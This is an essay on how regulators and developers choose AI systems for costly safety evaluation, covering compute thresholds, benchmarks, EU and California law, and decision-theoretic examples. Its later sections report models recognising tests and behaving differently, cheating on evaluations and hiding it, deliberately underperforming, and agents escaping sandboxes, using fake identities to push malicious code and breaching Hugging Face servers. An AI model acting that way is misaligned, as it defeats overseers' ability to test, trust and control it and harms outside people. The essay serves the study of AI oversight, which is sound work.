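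The critics are right that a prediction is useless if it arrives after the attack, which favours fixing exposed systems automatically, without waiting for a score. But this isn't a reason to treat every flaw as an emergency, because most flaws are still never exploited and engineers' time is limited. The case for prediction in 2026 is stronger for fixes that are expensive or risky than for those a machine can safely install overnight.

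### Testing chemicals on animals

In chemical safety, a predictive test can cost more than its result is worth. The standard way to find out whether a chemical might cause cancer is to give it to rats and mice for two years, which typically costs more than a million dollars. A regulator could instead rely on cheap laboratory tests, such as whether the chemical causes mutations in bacteria, or classify the chemical as dangerous or safe without testing it on animals. In *Information Value of the Rodent Bioassay*, Lave, Ennever and colleagues (1988) concluded that for most chemicals the animal test was not worth its cost.

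Suppose, for example, that restricting a harmless chemical costs society $1 million and allowing a carcinogen costs $10 million. If a chemical has a 5% chance of being a carcinogen, the expected cost is $500,000 if the regulator allows it and $950,000 if the regulator restricts it. The regulator should therefore allow it, and even a perfect test could save no more than $500,000. A perfect test could save at most about $900,000, when the chance that the chemical is a carcinogen is about 9%. A test that costs $1 million is therefore never worthwhile, however uncertain the regulator is.

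If a chemical is so widely used that both errors cost ten times as much, the same $1 million test can be worthwhile even if it is imperfect. Animal tests are imperfect because some chemicals cause cancer in rodents but not in people. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the $1 million test is worth running when the chance that the chemical is a carcinogen is between about 4% and 25%.

Cheap tests can make the two-year animal test unnecessary by moving a chemical out of this range. For a widely used chemical with a 10% chance of being a carcinogen, a negative result in bacteria might lower the chance to 3%, and the regulator could then allow it without using any animals. A positive result might raise the chance to 30%, and the regulator could then restrict it straight away. The two-year test is worth its cost only when the stakes are high and the cheap tests leave real doubt about whether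 to allow the chemical.

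## How AI systems are chosen for costly safety evaluation

An AI system may be able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network without its developer knowing that it can. Finding out requires a costly safety evaluation, in which experts spend days or weeks testing the system for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Treat-all would mean evaluating every system this way. Governments and companies instead choose systems using cheaper signals, mainly the amount of computation used in training, scores on automated tests called benchmarks, and resemblance to an earlier system.

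Here the population is AI systems, the outcome is serious harm, and the treatment is the evaluation together with any action it prompts, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. An evaluation, like the two-year animal test for chemicals, prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. A false positive is a system that gets a costly evaluation but would have done no serious harm without it, and a false negative is a harmful system that the selection rule leaves out.

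Most of the signals indicate what a system can already do, so they are closer to diagnosis than to prognosis. Whether a capable system causes harm also depends on who uses it, what tools they connect to it and how well its safeguards work.

### Thresholds in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". (A model is the trained network inside a system such as a chatbot.) These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

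The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what its model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces, include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. The law therefore has remedies for both false positives and false negatives, but the remedy for false negatives is probably weaker because someone has to notice a dangerous model before the Commission can designate it.

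Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way for developers to meet these duties. Developers who sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation, and some other parts of the process, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

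- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- Nothing else known about it suggests a material increase in risk.

Above the compute threshold, the Code is close to treat-all with exclusions. Evaluation is the default, and a developer needs evidence of low risk to avoid part of it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) and Haiku (small) models. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for each one.

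This relief is justified only if the evidence about the reference model is good. A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the Code's full assessment or if it was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A lack of such grounds is weaker evidence than a costly evaluation, because possibly nobody has looked hard for problems. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the process it skipped.

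California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The main duties apply only to developers that exceed the threshold and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require any particular test or the use of outside evaluators.

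Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but it better indicates how easily the company can afford to evaluate it. A company with revenue of $500 million a year can absorb a cost that might ruin a start-up. The revenue test therefore makes sense as a way to allow for a higher treatment threshold at small companies, even though a dangerous model from a small company would do just as much damage. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further laws may then be needed.

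### Cheap tests before expensive ones

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve leading companies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

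Multiple-choice tests don't directly measure how much an AI model would help a non-expert carry out a dangerous task. A more direct method is to give non-experts safe tasks that require similar skills and compare how well they do with and without the model. These trials need participants, laboratories and specialists, so companies have a reason to reserve them for models that a cheaper test has flagged.

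METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, sets out a two-stage policy. The company first runs low-cost benchmarks of general ability and of knowledge relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. It must begin full evaluations if the model reaches the cut-off for general ability or for any one of the dangerous subjects, or if the company has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Requiring only one of these conditions makes the rule more sensitive and less specific, which makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than fully evaluating a harmless one.

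At the second stage, testers look for tasks that a model must be able to do before it could do something dangerous. They then try to make the model succeed, including by retraining it and giving it better tools. If it still fails, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability too. The company repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one it evaluated. It also repeats the process at least every six months, because developers can improve a model without training a new one.

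In the template, METR leaves the cut-off scores for companies to fill in but suggests setting them below the scores of the best models of early 2024. This was a cautious choice when METR wrote the template. By December 2026, cut-offs that low would flag almost any capable new model, so the first stage would be nearly the same as treat-all, with an extra test to run.

In METR's comparison of companies, xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft's policy included a "deeper capability assessment" that rated each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, using qualitative descriptions instead of fixed scores.

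### How good the signals are

The AI Act sets a demanding standard for thresholds and benchmarks. They should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. There seem to be no published estimates of sensitivity and specificity for these signals like those for the Padua score. Estimating them would require running the costly evaluation on a sample of unflagged systems as well as flagged ones, but testers concentrate on the most advanced models. Researchers therefore know least about the risk among unflagged systems, which determines whether treat-all is better.

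The evidence for training compute is indirect. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that the thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observed relationship between the compute used to train a model and its performance. They call compute a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models. As with genetic markers for diabetes, a relationship that is reliable on average doesn't guarantee that a cut-off will separate individual cases well.

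#### The case for compute

Compute has practical advantages unrelated to its accuracy as a predictor. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run. Benchmark scores require a model to test, and depend on how skilfully the tester uses the model. The number of users is known only after release. Compute is also harder to dispute, because an outsider can check it, at least roughly, against a company's hardware.

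From January 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider these advantages: whether developers can tell early that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A more accurate signal that has none of these advantages might be worse, since companies would dispute it and regulators would learn too late which models to test.

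In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert group that advised California's governor similarly describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group advises policymakers to start from the policy's goal and to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust the cutoff. This supports using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to judge which are dangerous.

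#### Computation at the time of use

Training compute also misses what happens after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways in which a system can gain abilities at the time of use or become available to more people:

- It can spend more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts.
- A developer can connect it to tools and a memory, so that it works as an agent.
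- Developers can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model that runs on an ordinary computer.

In Ansari's example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations of training to answer well at the first attempt might need only 10²⁴ if it does more computation when answering. Its training would then use a tenth of the European threshold instead of ten times the threshold. A model's risk may also be different a year after training ends, when people have built better tools around it. The rapid malaria tests had a similar limitation, because they couldn't detect an infection that a woman would catch after her appointment.

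Ansari's claim that existing thresholds do not address computation at the time of use is true of the 10²⁵ presumption, but the European Code lists such computation among the possible triggers for additional light tests during a model's life. Under the Code, developers should also test a model with the tools its users are likely to have. SB 53 counts all the developer's later training but not computation at the time of use.

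Ansari concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but aren't enough on their own. He relies on other researchers' results and doesn't estimate how many dangerous systems the thresholds miss. He also reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems in use and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But none of them would be adequate against a highly capable state running the system itself, and a commercial provider can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer.

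#### Benchmarks

Benchmarks measure a model's capabilities more directly than compute does, since they test something the model can do. But METR's template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. A model that correctly answers questions about laboratory methods may still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment. A low score can also understate what a model can do if the testers didn't elicit its best performance.

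In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that many advanced models were scoring highly on routine cybersecurity tests. When nearly every model scores 95%, the benchmark can't rank them, and a cut-off flags either almost all of them or almost none. A senior scientist at Cisco told Axios that such scores might also mean companies were training on the tests. Some models now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which affects costly evaluations as well as routine tests.

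Harder benchmarks would separate models better, but they cost more. One testing company, EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

### How many models the thresholds catch

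Few models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when legislators chose that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will exceed it by the end of 2028. The table shows the paper's median forecasts, with 90% intervals, alongside earlier counts. The first count comes from Pistillo and Villalobos.

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 20 | None known |
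| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

There is no reliable count for December 2026. If the number of models grew steadily from the April 2025 figures to the median forecasts, about 65 would be above 10²⁵ and 11 above 10²⁶ by the end of the year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, which is consistent with rapid growth but doesn't give a total.

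Kumar and Manning's forecast could be too high or too low. They fitted their model to a database of notable AI models from 2017 to 2023, which leaves out many less prominent ones. They also had to assume how fast total computing power would grow and how companies would divide it between large and small models. Some models above the threshold don't fall under the European law because they are available only in other countries, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the law may also cover companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out.

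The Code's drafters think the threshold is becoming too broad. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of part of the Code, they say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They argue that the Act addresses risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and urge the Commission to raise the threshold, add other measures or make it easier to contest the presumption.

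The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. The July text of the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep the number of models above it stable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. This would suit testers who can evaluate only the largest models. But a model that was worth evaluating in 2026 doesn't become safer because someone trains a larger one in 2028. Raising the threshold avoids adding much danger only if the older capabilities have become less harmful, perhaps because defences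 have improved or because anyone who wanted them already has them.

### What an evaluation takes

Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 working days is appropriate for an evaluation, for most risks and testing methods. Testers need expertise in both AI and the danger in question, access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for repeated runs, and engineers to check that a low score isn't due to a software fault.

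Every signatory to the Code must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and manipulation of large numbers of people. If evaluating each risk took one team 20 days, each model would need 80 team-days. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, an average of about 37 models a year will pass 10²⁵ FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. Evaluating them all would occupy about 13 teams full time, which is not many for such a large industry. However, 20 days is a minimum, there will be more models in later years, and releases tend to be unevenly spaced.

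The testers who spoke to Axios complained mainly about time, access and computing costs. Some had only days to study a model before release, when they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A legal right to adequate time and access might solve this, but hiring more testers wouldn't.

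Regulators also need experts. The Code's drafters want the European AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warn that much of the available talent will go to places like the UK's AI Security Institute unless the Commission changes how it recruits.

Computing costs are rising because more capable models need longer tests. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimates that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. In the trend Bova used, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. At constant computing prices, the cost per task of tests that kept up with the models would therefore more than triple each year.

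Bova also simulated testers who can't afford to run the hardest tasks. When they used the usual scoring method, which adds up the share of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, they often noticed late, or never, that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The delay disappeared when they instead estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The simulation favors this second method because it generates results from the same type of curve that the method fits. Still, a cheap version of an evaluation can be much less sensitive than the full one, so spreading a fixed budget over more models could mean missing dangers in all of them.

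Published prices for complete evaluations are hard to find and would not include release delays or accidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The side effects of an evaluation can be serious, and they may be worst for the most capable models, which are also the models evaluators can learn the most from testing.

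Testing only before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims will already do damage during training or its developer's internal evaluations. If he is right, testers would need to start during training. This strengthens the case for using compute as a first signal, since a developer can decide from its planned compute whether to arrange an evaluation before there is a model to benchmark.

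## Working out whether to evaluate every AI system

Nobody knows how many hazardous AI systems the current selection rules leave out, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 5 of 100 AI systems are hazardous, and that each of the 5 would cause an expected loss of $250 million. A costly safety evaluation finds the hazard in 80% of hazardous systems, and the developer's fix then works half the time. Evaluating a system therefore avoids an expected loss of $100 million if the system is hazardous, and nothing if it is harmless.

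An easily obtained signal, such as training compute, has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity. It flags 41 systems, of which 3 are hazardous (7.3%), and leaves 59 unflagged, of which 2 are hazardous (3.4%).

| Cost of one evaluation | Treatment threshold | Gain from evaluating all | Gain from evaluating the flagged | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | $400 million | $259 million | Evaluate all |
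| $5 million | 5% | Nothing | $95 million | Evaluate the flagged |
| $8 million | 8% | −$300 million | −$28 million | Evaluate none |

By the threshold rule, evaluating every system is best if an evaluation costs less than $3.4 million. Evaluating only flagged systems is best between $3.4 million and $7.3 million. Above $7.3 million, no evaluation is worth its cost.

### The hazard rate among unflagged systems

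If each evaluation costs $1 million, a regulator who knew that fewer than 1% of unflagged systems were hazardous should not evaluate them. Establishing that the rate is this low takes a lot of testing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule of thumb for complications they have never seen. If a complication has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

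If the regulator evaluates all 59 unflagged systems and finds no hazards, the upper limit on the share of such systems that are hazardous is 3/59, or about 5%. If the true share were 3.4%, about one in eight batches of 59 would still contain no hazardous systems. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 evaluations that find no hazards, or 375 if each evaluation detects only 80% of hazards. About 37 new models a year are forecast to exceed the European compute threshold. At that rate, 300 evaluations would take about eight years, and the early results would by then describe obsolete systems.

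In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that decisions should use the expected rate, which combines the data with what people already knew, rather than the upper limit. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had a reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8%. Starting from the old agent's record, they estimate the risk at 0.022%, about 80 times lower.

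Unflagged AI systems have no such record, so the starting assumption about their hazard rate can determine whether to evaluate them. One standard way to represent ignorance is to treat every possible rate as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 1.6% after 59 clean evaluations. Another is to put more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which gives 0.8%. At $1 million an evaluation, the first estimate favours evaluating every system and the second favours evaluating only the flagged ones.

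A regulator could build a record by evaluating a random sample of unflagged systems. If testers instead picked the unflagged systems that worried them most, they would probably overestimate the rate among the rest.

The net cost of evaluating a random sample is lower than its price because the evaluations also prevent some harm. At $5 million each, evaluating 20 of the 59 systems costs $100 million and avoids an expected $68 million of losses, so the net cost of the information is $32 million. The sample has a 57% chance of including at least one of the two hazardous systems. At $1 million each, the evaluations cost $20 million, which is less than the expected losses they avoid.

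### How AI systems differ from patients

Some of the threshold rule's assumptions fit AI systems badly. The table changes one assumption in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Evaluate all if an evaluation costs less than | Evaluate none if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.4 million | $7.3 million |
| One flagged hazardous system slips below the cut-off | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
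| Evaluations find half as many hazards, or developers fix half as many | $1.7 million | $3.7 million |
| Evaluating flagged systems also leads to a fix for one unflagged hazardous system | $1.7 million | $9.8 million |
| The expected loss is ten times as large | $34 million | $73 million |
| Testing a hazardous system causes $10 million of harm on average | $3.1 million | $6.6 million |

#### Developers can influence the signal

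A company can plan a training run that stays just below a compute threshold, and it may also be able to dispute what counts toward the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that compute is hard to add up when developers train a model on data from other models. They also conclude from earlier AI rules in New York that many companies may do nothing to comply if companies alone decide whether a rule covers them. This is evidence that companies have opportunities to avoid a rule, but not that they deliberately do so.

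In the example, the signal becomes useless if the developer of just one flagged hazardous system gets it below the cut-off. Then 2 of 40 flagged systems and 3 of 60 unflagged ones are hazardous, which is 5% of each group. Evasion weakens the signal less if developers of harmless systems avoid the flag as often as developers of hazardous ones. If a third of all flagged systems got below the cut-off in this way, the hazard rate among unflagged systems would rise from 3.4% to 4.1%. Both cases strengthen the argument for evaluating every system.

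#### Models may behave differently in tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six language models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC above 0.7. The models therefore contain information about whether they are in a test, but this information may not affect their behavior.

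*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a model to do it. But Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour.

Research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how test awareness can make results hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

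| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently on the real internet than its figure suggests.

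Models can also look more capable than they are. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. AISI warns that its monitor may have missed some cheating. A model that deliberately did badly would be a more serious problem, because testers would pass it as safe. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that, at the end of 2025, AISI had seen models do this when told to, but not spontaneously.

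If evaluations miss hazards because models can tell they are being tested, each evaluation is worth less, and fewer systems are worth evaluating. More realistic tests would help, but they would also cost more, which is another reason to test fewer systems. Test awareness could instead favour evaluating more systems if the signal used to select them also depends on how a model behaves in a test, because more of the hazardous systems would then go unflagged.

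#### Related models share hazards

Six of the eight models attempted the attack at least once, and they came from two competing companies. AISI found an even more widespread weakness when it got around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

When testers find a hazard in one system, the developers of related systems know what to look for. Evaluating flagged systems can therefore protect some unflagged ones, which weakens the case for evaluating everything. If nearly every system has the same weakness, a regulator could skip the evaluation and require every developer to install the fix, which is also a treat-all policy because the fix is the treatment.

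Shared hazards also make clean results less informative. Suppose the 59 unflagged systems are variants of only 10 models, and variants of the same model always have the same hazards. The 59 clean evaluations then count as only 10, and the upper limit on the hazard rate rises from 5% to 26%.

#### The worst losses are hard to estimate

An expected loss of $250 million could come from a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $250 billion. Nobody has enough experience to tell whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The few dozen incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't help much, because the absence of a catastrophe among them is compatible with either probability.

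Suppose the regulator considers probabilities of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 equally likely. Evaluating a hazardous system then avoids an average loss of $370 million, and evaluating every system is best at any price up to $12.5 million. The highest of the three probabilities accounts for 90% of that average. Uncertainty about extreme losses therefore favours evaluating every system, as long as the evaluations can detect the hazards that would cause those losses.

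This doesn't justify using the worst plausible figure for every input. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism and can make a comparison between options incoherent. A cautious figure can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Winkler and colleagues describe a baby who tested positive for a rare disorder on a test with no known false positives. The baby's estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper limit for the false positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate.

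#### Someone has to act on the results

AISI can't approve or ban a model. It gives its findings to the developers, who decide what to do (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*).

Developers can fail to use even their own warnings. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents in a training run were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's findings were. They fixed the faults they knew about and resumed testing, but the agents regained internet access within days and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then isolated the model and delayed other training, which shows that a developer can act forcefully once it understands a problem.

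Outside testers also need access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House then asked both companies not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them.

If developers ignore half of the findings, evaluations are half as useful, and the regulator should do fewer of them. A law that required evaluations of all systems but gave nobody the power to delay a release might produce many reports without getting many problems fixed.

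#### Testing can cause harm

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

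Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with incidents, or about a fifth of its 43 runs. Five of the other models had no such incidents in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 7%.

OpenAI's incident was more serious. Its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic later reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company considered their impact minimal, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

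Testers responded by testing less or taking more precautions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Testing without internet access is safer, but it is less like real use and may miss hazards.

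Harm during testing comes mostly from hazardous systems, which are also the ones most worth evaluating, so a moderate amount of harm makes little difference to the example. The precautions may matter more, because if every evaluation needs a secure environment and constant monitoring, testing harmless systems also becomes more expensive, which makes evaluating every system less attractive.

### The case against evaluating every system

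Delay could be one of the largest costs of evaluating every system. The European Code's minimum of 20 working days is about 28 calendar days. If each day's delay costs the developer and its users $100,000, the total cost of a $1 million evaluation is $3.8 million. In the example, that is enough to make evaluating only flagged systems the better policy. Developers could avoid some of the delay by letting testers start during training.

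The burden would fall hardest on small developers. Bommasani and colleagues say that regulation should be proportionate, so that organisations have the resources to comply. But they advise against general exemptions based on a developer's size. They cite the influence of the Chinese company DeepSeek and note that Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly few employees. Public funding, where it is available, would be better than an exemption. An evaluation uses the same resources whoever pays for it, so a small company's system should get one if its risk is above the threshold.

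Testers with a fixed budget might also have to make each evaluation shallower to cover every system. In the example, $205 million pays for either a $5 million evaluation of each flagged system or a $2.05 million evaluation of all 100. Testing everything reaches five hazardous systems instead of three, so it is better only if the cheaper evaluation is more than 60% as effective as the full one. It may be less effective than that, because AISI saw the attacks by Mythos 5 during long, difficult tasks, which a tester short of time or money would cut first.

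Finally, a clean result can make people careless. One in five hazardous systems in the example passes its evaluation. If each mistaken pass led users to drop other precautions, adding $500 million to the expected loss, evaluating a hazardous system would bring no benefit on average. Evaluators can reduce this danger by withholding verdicts they can't support. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

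Evaluating every AI system can give false reassurance, but so can evaluating only flagged systems. A flagged system can still pass by mistake, and people may assume that an unflagged system is safe although nobody has tested it. Delay and shallow testing are stronger objections to evaluating every system, because both get worse as the number of evaluations grows.

### Mixed designs

A regulator can also choose something between a full evaluation and nothing. The table adds two mixed designs to the example: a light test before any full evaluation, and an exemption for systems similar to one that testers have already evaluated. The figures are based on the assumptions that a light test costs $200,000 and has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and that 50 systems qualify for the exemption, one of which is hazardous.

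| Policy | Gain if a full evaluation costs $1 million | Gain if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate all | $400 million | Nothing |
| Evaluate those flagged by the cheap signal | $259 million | $95 million |
| Light test for all, full evaluation for those it flags | $357 million | $265 million |
| Exempt similar systems, evaluate the rest | $350 million | $150 million |

At $5 million, the light test is by far the best policy, because it finds four of the five hazardous systems and requires only 23 full evaluations. At $1 million, evaluating every system is still better, because one of the 77 systems that pass the light test is hazardous, and that rate of 1.3% is above the 1% threshold.

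A light test may not reach 80% accuracy, especially if it only asks a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked the software project and tried it on seven models. Six of them often continued the attack even in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Models that had cheated also admitted it less than half the time when AISI asked them. A light test should therefore have a model do something, such as a short version of a realistic task. If the test were only as accurate as the cheap signal, the $20 million spent on it would be wasted.

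The hazard rate among the exempted systems is 2%, so exempting them is worthwhile if evaluation costs $5 million but not if it costs $1 million.

AISI's results are a reason not to judge models' similarity by their name or developer. GPT-5.5 never attempted the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The European Code would probably not have exempted the later models based on GPT-5.5's results, because they are more capable and would probably score higher on the Code's benchmarks. But similar benchmark scores aren't enough either. In AISI's study of cheating, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how developers train a model. An exemption is safest when a model has nearly the same training as the reference model as well as similar scores.

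Regulators with limited capacity can combine ranking with random checks. Suppose testers can evaluate only 30 of the 100 systems. If they choose all 30 from the flagged group, they test an average of 2.2 hazardous systems. If they choose 25 flagged systems and 5 random unflaggged ones, they test an average of 2.0, so the random checks add about $20 million in expected losses. Public agencies face a similar choice when they decide whom to help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite work by Wilder and Welle on balancing immediate needs against gathering information.

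The $20 million for random checks makes evasion less attractive, because a developer who keeps a system just below the cut-off still has about a one-in-12 chance of an evaluation. The regulator also starts to learn the hazard rate among unflagged systems, though slowly, since five random checks have only a 16% chance of including a hazardous system. Testers can randomly check systems that passed a light test or qualified for an exemption, too. If random checks find hazards about as often as evaluations of flagged systems do, the signal isn't helping to identify hazardous systems, and the regulator should replace it or choose systems by lottery.
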